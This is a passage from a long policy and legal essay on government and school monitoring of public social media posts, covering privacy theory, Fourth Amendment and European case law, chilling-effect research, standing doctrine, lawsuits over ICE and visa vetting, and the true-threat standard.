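Protests sometimes turn violent, and police who know what to expect can keep rival groups apart, close roads and have ambulances ready. The attack on the Capitol is the strongest American example. Many people had openly discussed violence online beforehand, and *Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by Senate committee staff, criticized the FBI and DHS for failing to take the warnings seriously enough. But the agencies already had many of those warnings, including tips from the public and from a social media company. Collecting more posts would not have helped much if officials still misjudged the ones they already had.

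Police also have a better chance of predicting trouble at an event than of picking out a dangerous person. Suppose that 1 demonstration in 20 turns violent, and that some warning sign, such as open calls to bring weapons, is ten times as common before the violent ones. The sign raises the odds of violence from 1:19 to 10:19, or about a 1 in 3 chance. These numbers are invented, but violent demonstrations certainly make up a much larger share of all demonstrations than real threats do of all posts.

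To plan for a demonstration, police mainly need to know its time, place, route and likely size, and whether opponents are coming. An officer can usually find this out from a public event page or by calling the organizers. Police don't need a list of attendees, a search of the organizers' old posts or a score for how people feel about the police, and they can stop monitoring when the event is over. If someone calls for violence, the officer can investigate that person and leave the others alone.

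This approach would fail, for example, when a riot starts within hours of a rumor, as in Southport, because there is no organizer to call. Police would then have to search more widely by place and topic for a few days, but they could still look for targets and meeting points instead of opinions.

A ban on monitoring protests would be too loose if it had a general exception for public safety. In 2015, a Social Sentinel employee suggested that the University of North Texas forbid protest monitoring except when a protest threatened public safety. It is unclear whether the university adopted the rule. Under such a rule, an official could justify monitoring any protest by saying it was the only way to know whether the protest was dangerous. The exception would work better if police first needed a specific sign of violence, such as a tip or an explicit call to attack someone.

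ICE could apply the same standard by asking its contractor to report only posts that threaten violence against its staff or buildings, or that publish an employee's home address. It would lose the count of negative references and would miss an attacker who had only criticized the agency. But the present program would probably miss that attacker too, because the person's posts would look like those of many other critics.

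## Is there a privacy right in a post that anyone can read?

The simplest defense of monitoring is that it collects nothing private. On this view, people chose to publish their posts, police may read whatever any other citizen may read, and anyone who objects can stop posting. ICE wrote in one document that people can opt out of its monitoring by not posting (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*).

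Courts have mostly found no privacy right in public posts. In 2012, New York prosecutors sought old tweets by Malcolm Harris, whom police had arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march. The judge compared tweeting to screaming out of a window and found "no reasonable expectation of privacy". The ruling came from a New York City criminal court, whose decisions don't bind other judges. Brookings' *How to reform police monitoring of social media* quotes the line but wrongly attributes it to an appeals court.

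This argument is convincing for real threats. Someone who publicly threatens a school can't reasonably complain when a parent forwards the post to the police. Even the Brennan Center, a leading critic of mass monitoring, accepts that a specific and credible threat in a public post can justify an FBI investigation.

Telling people to stop posting if they want privacy is weak advice, because a student with no accounts still appears in classmates' photographs and on the team's public page. Some people also lose more than others by giving up social media. Levinson-Waldman (2019), in *Private Eyes, They're Watching You*, cites a Pew survey in which half of Black and Hispanic users called these sites important places to express political views, compared with 32 percent of white users. Making an account private may not keep the police out, since about two-thirds of the police departments in another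 survey she cites used undercover accounts. Most people can't find out how their local police use these tools. Of 157 jurisdictions the Brennan Center examined in 2016, only 18 had published a policy.

Treating a police officer as just another reader is also misleading, because an officer, unlike a neighbor, can look up a post's author in a police database or arrest them.

### Contextual integrity

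In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about how information should travel, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. A doctor, for example, may discuss a patient's drinking problem with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In her view, information that is no longer secret is still not free for all uses. Whether sharing it violates privacy depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

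Amanda Lafrenais tweeted a joke about her cats, and Social Sentinel sent it to a Texas school district, where it reached a superintendent and a police chief as a report of a possible threat. On Nissenbaum's view, this change in who received the tweet and how it was presented could violate Lafrenais's privacy, even though the tweet was never secret.

In a more serious case, a New York teenager spent more than a year in the Rikers Island jail. Brookings reports that the district attorney mistook him for a gang member based on Facebook photographs and posts he had "liked". The people in the photographs were his neighbors and relatives, and friends often "like" each other's posts as a courtesy.

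The norms are hard to determine. Strangers constantly quote and mock each other's tweets, so nobody can claim that only followers were supposed to read a public tweet. Someone who tags ICE in an angry post presumably wants the agency to see it. The norms about threats also favor telling the police. For example, a passenger who overhears a man on a bus planning a shooting ought to call them.

Under this theory, therefore, someone who posts a real threat has a weak privacy claim, while the claim is much stronger for people whose harmless posts reach officials because of a software error, who are the great majority of those flagged. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override old norms if it serves important values better. A school could argue that scanning does this by protecting students, but it would need evidence that scanning works, and there is very little.

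### Practical obscurity

A post can be open to everyone and still have almost no readers. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, after a phrase in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman, Charles Medico. Much of the information in such records was already public, but it was scattered among courthouses and police stations. The Supreme Court refused to order the record's release because a computerized summary threatens privacy in a way that scattered files do not.

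An officer who takes 10 seconds to read a public post would need about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks, to read a million. A police department would need a very good reason to spend that much time, whereas software can scan the same posts cheaply every day. Brookings notes that one officer can watch dozens of accounts without leaving a desk but can physically follow only one car.

Still, *Reporters Committee* is a weak precedent for limiting police monitoring. The case was about whether the Freedom of Information Act required the government to release a file the FBI had already compiled. The Court did not tell the FBI to stop compiling such files.

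Obscurity also shrinks as search tools improve, so a privacy right based on it would shrink too. The argument from obscurity is stronger as a claim about police power. When watching people was expensive, police had to choose whom to watch, which limited abuse even where no law did. If software removes that limit, legislators may need to replace it with a rule.

### A profile built from public posts

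Aggregation combines many harmless facts into something revealing. Suppose a woman posts publicly under a nickname. In October, she shares a picture of herself finishing a local race with her number visible. The running club's public page lists runners' names and numbers, so anyone who compares the two posts can identify her. Other pictures show her in hospital scrubs and on a picket line. Most Tuesday evenings, she posts from outside the same church hall. In March, she writes, "365 days. Thank you all." In a picture from a June wedding, she is the only guest at her table without wine. Together, the last three details suggest that she is recovering from an alcohol addiction.

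An analyst might infer that she is a nurse, supports her union and is recovering from a drinking problem. Suppose that 1 in 50 adults is in recovery, which makes the prior odds 1 to 49. Suppose also that the anniversary post is 10 times as common among people in recovery as among others, the weekly church visits 5 times and the missing wine 3 times. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 150, to about 3 to 1. The analyst can then be about 75 percent confident that she is in recovery, which she never told the public and which could damage her career.

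By the same figures, there is a 25 percent chance that the analyst is wrong. Perhaps the woman being profiled gave up smoking a year ago, sings in a choir on Tuesdays and was driving home from the wedding. Her profile would then contain a false medical history, which she would probably never get a chance to correct.

Real data also support this kind of inference. In a 2013 study, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analyzed the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one person from each group, their model could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85 percent of the time and a Christian from a Muslim 82 percent of the time. This is much easier than finding members of a small group in a whole city.

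Detectives and biographers have always combined public facts, and nobody thinks they need permission for every inference. But a detective normally starts with a crime or a suspect, whereas software can build profiles of people who have done nothing to attract attention. Police in Fresno, California, for example, used a program called Beware that searched public records and social media and gave people a green, yellow or red threat score.

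Aggregation matters more for some products than for others. A watch list or a searchable history builds a profile of a person, while a scanner that scores each post separately and deletes the harmless ones does not. An official who checks an alert by reading the author's old posts also builds a profile, and learns far more about the person than the flagged post revealed.

### Children

The argument that an author accepted the risk is weakest for children. Many platforms let people join at 13, and children that age tend to write for their friends and may not think about other readers. The 13-year-old who joked about a sitcom character could hardly have guessed that following her old school's account would send her tweets to officials in Texas.

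Adults might reply that children need supervision because they don't foresee consequences. A teacher who finds a note about suicide should act on it, whoever the child meant to read it, and a school should likewise respond when it learns that one of its students is in danger. The need for supervision gives weaker support for sending the post to the police or scanning the posts of children the school doesn't teach. And if a 13-year-old's poor judgment is the reason for monitoring, the child's decision to post publicly can't also count as informed consent to it.

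### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including public schools. Judges first have to decide whether an action was a "search", because the amendment doesn't apply if it was not.

The modern test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth to record Charles Katz's calls about illegal bets. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, although the agents never entered the booth. Under the resulting test, police conduct a search if they intrude on something a person tried to keep private and society considers the expectation of privacy reasonable. But the Court also said that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", a description that fits a public post very well.

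Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

Lower courts have used similar reasoning even for posts that were not public. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), a federal court in New York ruled that a man lost any expectation of privacy when he shared posts with Facebook friends, because a friend could show them to the police. In *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against a man who had accepted a Snapchat friend request from an undercover Boston officer. Someone claiming a privacy right in a public post therefore has a very difficult case.

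#### The argument from Carpenter

The best argument for treating mass collection as a search comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Supreme Court ruled that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though a phone company held them and many of his movements had been in public.

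Part of the reasoning was that following a suspect for weeks used to be so expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording everywhere they went. The records also covered everyone, and police could look back through them without having first chosen a suspect. All of this applies to an archive of public posts, which can show a person's friends, beliefs and moods over ten years.

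The comparison with Carpenter is imperfect, because his phone created the records automatically, while people write posts for others to read. The Court also stressed that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A post reveals what happens there only if someone chooses to write about it.

Some courts have nevertheless protected the privacy of what people do in public. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against a program whose planes photographed most of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. Although anyone could see a person walking down the street, nobody could normally reconstruct weeks of a whole city's movements. More recently, federal and state courts have ruled against the warrantless use of license plate readers, according to Lawfare's *States & Localities*. A judge could apply the same reasoning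 to posts, but no American court appears to have held that collecting public posts in bulk is a search.

#### Chatrie v. United States

In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided its first major case on a digital dragnet. Police had no suspect in the robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they got a warrant requiring Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains that this kind of warrant, called a geofence warrant, starts with a place instead of a suspect. Google found 19 users, and police narrowed the list to three, including Okello Chatrie.

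In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that obtaining phone location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Five justices joined the main opinion, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. The Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

Parts of the opinion help opponents of mass collection. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the danger came from the government's access to an enormous database, a "virtual panopticon", and that taking only a few hours of data from it did not remove the danger. A lawyer told The Record that the Court was looking at what the technology can do, not just what police had done with it. By that reasoning, a vendor's archive of everyone's posts could be a problem even if an officer opens only one person's file.

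But the opinion also poses a serious obstacle to privacy claims over public posts. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not "truly shared" his location with Google in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it, whereas people who post publicly do want others to see what they write. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as depending on how sensitive the data are and whether the user's purpose was to let the third party have them. A large collection of posts might be sensitive enough, but the people who wrote them would probably lose on the question of purpose.

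The Court's treatment of time in *Chatrie* may hurt people who challenge the monitoring of public posts. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and Kagan replied that the amount of information does not determine whether something is a search. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) warns that ignoring duration could harm privacy where a brief look is lawful but long observation may not be. Reading one public post is clearly lawful, and if quantity never matters, a government lawyer could argue that reading a million is lawful too. The opinion doesn't go that far, because it also reaffirms *Carpenter*, which was partly about how much the records revealed.

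Gorsuch would have asked whether the data were Chatrie's property. He noted that Chatrie could edit and delete his location history and that Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. People who post publicly can usually edit and delete their posts too, but they have not tried to keep anyone out, so this approach would probably not protect public posts either.

Experts disagree about how far the decision reaches. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, called it an "expansive pro-privacy opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. Neither reading clearly covers public posts. State courts have sometimes denied privacy protection to much more private material. According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's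 highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

A ruling that all scanning is a search would also be hard to apply. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge can issue one only if there is a "fair probability" of finding it. Before a scan, police have no particular author in mind, and an alert with a precision of 0.09 percent falls far short of a fair probability. Such a ruling might therefore end police scanning except in emergencies. Schools have more freedom, because the Supreme Court has let them search students on reasonable suspicion, but a scan of a whole town starts without suspicion of anyone.

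A narrower rule would require a warrant only when police assemble a long history of one person's posts. It would cover the profile of the woman in the example but not ordinary reading. The line would be hard to draw, because a judge would have to decide whether police need a warrant after 50 posts or 5,000, and whether the count starts again the next day. Kagan raised similar questions about hours of location data as a reason not to draw such a line.

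### Europe

European judges give more weight to what the state does with information than to whether it was secret. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Any government interference must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and the government must show that the interference is necessary in a democratic society.

In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can be part of private life if the authorities systematically collect and store it. Romania's intelligence service had kept a file on Aurel Rotaru that went back to his student days. The file wrongly linked him with a far-right movement, apparently because the service had confused him with someone of the same name. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the court applied similar reasoning to police records about an elderly protester.

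*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to social media monitoring. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, then used facial recognition to identify him. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, even though he had demonstrated in public and anyone could see the pictures. The judges gave particular weight to the use of facial recognition and the fact that his protest was peaceful, so the case does not establish that every police search of Telegram is illegal.

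European Union countries also have a separate law for police data, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Police need a legal basis for processing personal data, and the processing must be necessary for their work. For sensitive data, such as religion, health and political opinions, it must be strictly necessary, with safeguards. The directive allows police to process sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the other requirements still apply.

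The EU's highest court has interpreted similar words narrowly in cases about companies. In a 2023 case against Meta, it said users make such data public only if they clearly choose to show it to an unlimited number of people. In 2024, it ruled that Facebook could not use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, just because he had mentioned it at a public event. If judges applied this reasoning to police, the woman in the example would have made her anniversary post public, but not the medical history that an analyst inferred from it.

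Britain has left the EU but is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Home Office guidance, an officer who looks briefly at someone's public page usually needs no special authorization, but an officer who covertly returns to it repeatedly to build up a picture of the person may need it. This partly solves the problem American courts have in deciding how the amount of monitoring affects privacy. Officers still have to judge when repeated visits become surveillance, however, and authorization normally comes from a senior officer, not a judge.

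None of this prohibits European police from looking for threats in public posts. A legislature can provide a broad legal basis, and people who don't know that police have collected their posts are unlikely to complain. But a European police force that copied ICE's monitoring would have to justify each part of it. It could probably defend a search for threats against its staff. A file of named critics would be much harder to defend because it would record their political opinions, and their having expressed those opinions in public would not be enough to justify it.

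## Does monitoring make people say less, and can they sue over it?

People who know that officials read their posts may give up lawful speech or association because they fear the consequences, which is called a chilling effect. For example, a student might delete an angry post about ICE or decide not to organize a rally. Deterring someone from posting a true threat doesn't count, because true threats are not lawful speech.

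The theory that monitoring makes people say less relies heavily on uncertainty. People seldom know who will read their posts, what the reader will treat as a threat, or what will happen next. Vendors keep their phrase lists secret, so people can't know which words to avoid. The law professor Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people who can't tell exactly where a legal limit lies will stay well inside it, and so give up lawful speech.

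In a simple model, a person stays silent if

p × L > b

where p is the chance of punishment as the person sees it, L is how bad the punishment would be, and b is the benefit of posting. Suppose a comment is worth $1 to a foreign student and to a citizen. The student would value losing her right to stay in the country at $100,000, so she keeps quiet if she thinks the risk is higher than 1 in 100,000. The citizen mainly fears a visit from federal agents, which he would pay $500 to avoid, so he posts unless he thinks the risk is above 1 in 500. The same program could therefore silence many noncitizens and hardly affect citizens.

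The model leaves out social pressure. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar who has studied chilling effects for a decade, argues that people who feel watched also tend to conform to what they think others expect, even if nobody threatens to punish them.

Under either explanation, monitoring can make people say less only if they know or suspect that it exists. Most of the people whose tweets Social Sentinel scanned had probably never heard of the company, so the scanning is unlikely to have silenced many of them before reporters wrote about it.

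### What people read and search for

The best-known evidence comes from comparing what people did before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how much internet traffic the agency collected.

In a 2016 study, Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell suddenly after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the analysis, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Other groups of articles did not show the same pattern. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn readers to these articles, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

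Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews found a smaller effect in Google data. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a few percent relative to other searches. Sören Preibusch reported in 2015 that the disclosures had hardly changed how people protected their privacy online. These findings are compatible because people can avoid an article about car bombs without installing privacy software.

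None of these percentages applies directly to public posts. People expect privacy when they read and search but an audience when they post publicly, and those most afraid of being watched may never have posted. However, a post often carries its author's name, which could strengthen the fear of punishment.

### What people are willing to post

Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment bears more directly on whether monitoring makes people say less. She randomly assigned some of 255 participants to read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or "like" it. The reminder mainly affected participants who considered surveillance justified, making them less willing to speak if they thought most Americans disagreed with them. It did not have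 this effect on people who firmly opposed surveillance.

This suggests that monitoring could silence minority opinions in particular. The finding is fragile, though, because it depends on a combination of three things (the reminder, the participant's view of surveillance and the perceived majority opinion), and 255 people is a small sample for detecting such a combination reliably. The study also measured only what participants said they would do. In 2019, further work by Stoycheff and three colleagues indicated that surveillance can discourage lawful political activity as well as illegal acts, but it too measured intentions.

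People seem more likely to predict that they would say less under surveillance than to report having done so. In another study, Penney asked about 1,200 American internet users how they would react to government surveillance, and 62 percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. But in a Pew survey of 475 adults in late 2014 and early 2015, only 15 percent of those who had heard of the government's surveillance programs said they used social media less because of them, and 13 percent said they avoided certain terms online. The samples and questions differed, so the gap is only a rough sign that people exaggerate how they would react.

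Groups with more reason to worry don't always report a larger effect. Dawinder Sidhu surveyed 311 Muslim Americans in 2007, and about 8 percent said they had changed how they used the internet because they thought the government might be monitoring them. PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013, and 28 percent said they had curtailed or avoided social media. Writers who were already upset about surveillance may have been more willing to answer.

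The clearest contrary result about real public posts comes from Saudi Arabia. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from 2010 to 2017. Critics whom the government had imprisoned posted less dissent after their release, but their followers did not, and some criticized the ruling family more than before. If imprisoning critics did not silence their followers, monitoring may not silence many Americans. But the arrests made martyrs of well-known people, and a private alert to a school official does not have that effect.

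There appears to be no published study of whether people post less where a school or police force scans public posts. A researcher could compare cities that announced a scanner with similar cities that had none, but would need to track changes in posting over time because people often hold back for other reasons. In a Facebook study published in 2013, 71 percent of 3.9 million users typed at least one post or comment over 17 days and then did not publish it.

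### Students who know they are monitored

Surveys of students mostly cover monitoring of school accounts and devices. In 2021, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that 58 percent of students whose schools used monitoring software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew they were being monitored. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. In a 2023 survey of 502 students aged 14 to 18 for the ACLU, 32 percent said they always felt watched, and about a quarter worried that surveillance limited what they felt able to look up online.

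These students had often been told about the software, and many could not do their schoolwork without it. But a teenager with a public Instagram account may not know that anyone scans it, and can avoid scanning of public posts by making it private. The figures therefore probably overstate how much scanning public posts makes students say less. They are more relevant to products that also scan school accounts, such as Navigate360's.

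The harm from self-censorship depends on what people stop saying or searching for. A student who stops joking about shootings loses very little, but one who stops searching for help with depression may come to harm, and the software was supposed to help that student.

### Laird and Clapper

Even someone who has clearly stopped posting may be unable to challenge monitoring in federal court. Plaintiffs need standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Two 5–4 Supreme Court decisions make standing hard to show.

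*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned an Army program that collected information about civilian political activity, much of it from news reports and public meetings. Arlo Tatum and other activists said the program discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled that a subjective "chill" was no substitute for a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. Tatum could not show that the Army had done anything to him beyond watching. Someone who objects to automated scanning of public posts is in much the same position.

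In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They believed the government was probably collecting their conversations with foreign contacts, and some had paid to travel abroad and talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled less than four months before Snowden's disclosures began. It found their fears too speculative because the injury had to be "certainly impending", and said that plaintiffs can't create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

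The two rulings make it hard for plaintiffs to sue, because proving that the government watched a particular person usually takes records that only the government has, and ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it collects. In the model above, a very small risk is also enough to silence someone with a lot to lose, but it would not meet the courts' test that harm be "certainly impending".

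There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, anyone who disliked a government program could ask a judge to supervise the program, and judges would have to rule without knowing how officials used it.

Courts have allowed some plaintiffs to sue over surveillance. In *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court let churches sue after immigration agents secretly recorded their services, because members had stopped taking part. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), another appeals court let Muslims challenge police surveillance that they said had singled them out for their religion, because unequal treatment was itself an injury.

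### The unions' suit

Three labor unions are making a similar argument about social media. In October 2025, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) sued the State Department, DHS and other agencies over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. The UAW represents many graduate students as well as factory workers.

The amended complaint (EFF, 2026) describes officials' public threats of consequences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represents the unions in the case. In April 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards, posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" about its social media vetting. Guidance from March 2026 instructs USCIS officers to weigh "anti-American" views heavily against an applicant and gives the post "Stop Israeli Terror in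 Palestine" as an example of what to look for. The State Department tells many visa applicants to make their accounts public and has said that a private account may suggest evasiveness. Making an account private, the usual advice to people who don't want the government to read their posts, could therefore hurt a noncitizen's application.

The unions claim that the government violates the First Amendment by punishing particular opinions, making coercive threats, forcing people to give up anonymity, and depriving other members of speech they have a right to hear. They also claim that the program breaks the law on how agencies make decisions.

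To show harm, each union surveyed its members. The table covers only respondents who already knew about the monitoring.

| Union | Knew about the monitoring | Changed their social media use | Noncitizens who changed it | Refrained from posting | Deleted an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) | 384 | 122 |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 33 | 16 |
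| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 274 | 89 |

Across the three unions, about 83 percent of noncitizens changed how they used social media, compared with 37 percent of other respondents. That fits the model, since noncitizens have far more to lose. Citizens also had reasons to be careful, and some said they feared for foreign students they knew.

These surveys are weak evidence of how common the chill is. The unions ran them to support a lawsuit, members chose whether to answer, and the questions described the monitoring as "viewpoint-driven". Leaving out people who had not heard of it also raises the percentages. If they are included, and none of them changed anything because of the program, the overall share falls from 44 percent to at most about 29 percent. But the surveys are better evidence that some members were harmed, which is mainly what the unions need to show to have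 standing.

Individual members describe losses that a judge can recognize more easily than a feeling of being watched. One CWA member, a permanent resident, deleted an X account and made a widely followed Instagram account private, which hurt the member's job prospects. The member also stopped organizing and attending campus protests about Palestine and removed the subject from a course. A UAW member gave up a leadership role, and some of the union's supporters declined to vote in a union election for fear of surveillance.

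### The government's answers and the ruling

Government lawyers responded that none of this amounts to an injury a court can consider. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argues that the unions have not identified any member whom the government is watching, and that a warning to "everyone" is not a credible threat against anyone in particular. Twelve of the 23 anonymous members said they expected to apply for a visa or another immigration benefit, but none was applying at the time.

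The lawyers' argument about the odds has some merit. USCIS reported 12,502 social media checks for "anti-American" views in fiscal year 2025, and it expects a new rule to require account names from about 3.5 million people a year. If it checked 12,502 of those people, that would be about 1 in 280. If 1 check in 100 led to someone losing the right to stay, the risk would be about 1 in 28,000, which is far from "certainly impending" but more than three times the risk needed to silence the student in the model. The real risk could be higher, because the State Department also says it continuously vets all 55 million visa holders.

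The government also notes that some members became more active in their unions. The unions agree, but say this was especially true of citizens, while dozens of other members withdrew. The program would still harm noncitizens if it silenced them, even if it made citizens more active. The government's lawyers also argue that the program can't be blamed for members withdrawing from ordinary union work, because labor organizing is not among the views it supposedly targets. But people who don't know what officials will object to are likely to avoid related subjects too, especially at rallies where somebody might photograph them.

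The government also argues that an order against the program would interfere with deportations. Congress has restricted trial courts' power to do that. The unions reply that they are challenging surveillance and threats that come before any deportation case.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the unions had standing on behalf of their members and for harm to the unions themselves, and that he had the power to hear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The docket showed no later ruling as of November 14. The decision matters because *Laird* usually ends such cases at this stage, but it does not establish that the program is unconstitutional. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiffs'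 factual claims are true, and the unions will later have to prove theirs.

Other courts' rulings have varied. In June 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge to a rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the two documentary film groups that sued had not shown that winning would repair the harm they described. Even a plaintiff with a real injury can lose on that ground. For example, an applicant might stay silent even without the rule if visa officers could still search for the applicant's posts.

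### The suits over ICE

On December 2, 2026, Krištopaitytė reported that two ICE units' monitoring of public posts by the agency's critics had prompted a First Amendment lawsuit. A class action backed by the ACLU, which a judge unsealed a week earlier, challenges a later step, the government's attempts to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that the ACLU sued in Washington on behalf of four unnamed social media users. Its lawyers say prosecutors have issued dozens of grand jury subpoenas to companies including Meta, Bluesky and X in a matter called "Investigation 18". They describe it as a "bad-faith fishing expedition" meant to help the government retaliate against critics. The ACLU also says the government turned to grand juries, which work in secret,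 after users and companies resisted its earlier demands.

One plaintiff responded to an ICE-related shooting by writing, "Burn ICE to the ground. Burn DHS to the ground. Salt the earth." An investigator could at least claim that post made them worry about arson. Another plaintiff, a college student, directed an expletive at ICE, DHS and Trump but made no threat. A judge who thinks the government had an honest reason to look into some of the posts may be reluctant to call the whole investigation bad faith.

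These four people should find it easier than the unions to show an injury, because the government has taken a specific step against each of them. A unanimous Supreme Court ruling from April 2026 also helps them. The Court ruled for First Choice, a New Jersey group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers whose donor information the state's attorney general had subpoenaed. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena injured the group as soon as the state issued it, because it would discourage donors, even though no court had enforced it.

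The government's lawyers in the unions' case say the same decision supports their side. They argue that First Choice had been singled out, while the plaintiffs in *Laird* objected only to a program's existence. That distinction would help the ACLU's clients and hurt people whose posts the government merely collects.

The ACLU still has to win on the merits. Judges normally presume that a grand jury subpoena is proper, and they upheld four earlier ones aimed at ICE's critics. The Supreme Court suggested in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment might limit a grand jury investigation conducted in bad faith, which helps explain the ACLU's choice of words. DHS and the prosecutors' office did not respond to requests for comment, and the government's written answer is due on December 14. Chief Judge James Boasberg has scheduled a hearing for January 6, 2027. Even if the ACLU wins,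 ICE could keep reading public posts and counting the negative ones, because the requested order would stop only the investigation that tries to identify their authors.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued in July 2026 over DHS records on protesters and legal observers. They say the department retaliated against some people by revoking their access to faster airport screening. If they can prove it, they will have shown the kind of concrete harm that was missing in *Laird*.

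These cases are less useful to people who object to a local scanner. A Texas hunter who stops posting deer pictures because the school district might flag them has not been subpoenaed and does not risk losing a visa. He would have to show that the district had flagged him and acted on it, or was about to, and he may not even know whether the scanner exists. A state court might be more open to his case, since states set their own rules on standing. Students whose school accounts have been searched, like those suing in Kansas, are in a better position, because the search itself can count as an injury.

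## When can police or a school punish someone for a flagged post?

An alert alone is never enough to punish anyone. To convict someone of making a threat, American prosecutors must prove that the post was a true threat and that its author had some awareness of how people would take it. A public school can suspend a student on weaker grounds, but it generally has to connect the post with serious trouble at school. Police and schools can investigate a post without meeting either standard. Some people have spent weeks or months in jail before anyone applied either standard to their posts.

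### True threats and recklessness

The Supreme Court set the criminal standard in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). According to the opinion, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, some suggested he was following her, and one read, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. At Counterman's trial, Colorado had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and the jury convicted him.

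The Supreme Court threw out the judgment. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the state also had to prove recklessness, meaning that Counterman "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his messages as threatening violence. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights* (2024) describes a reckless speaker as one who knows that others could regard the words as threatening violence and says them anyway. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone or planned an attack.

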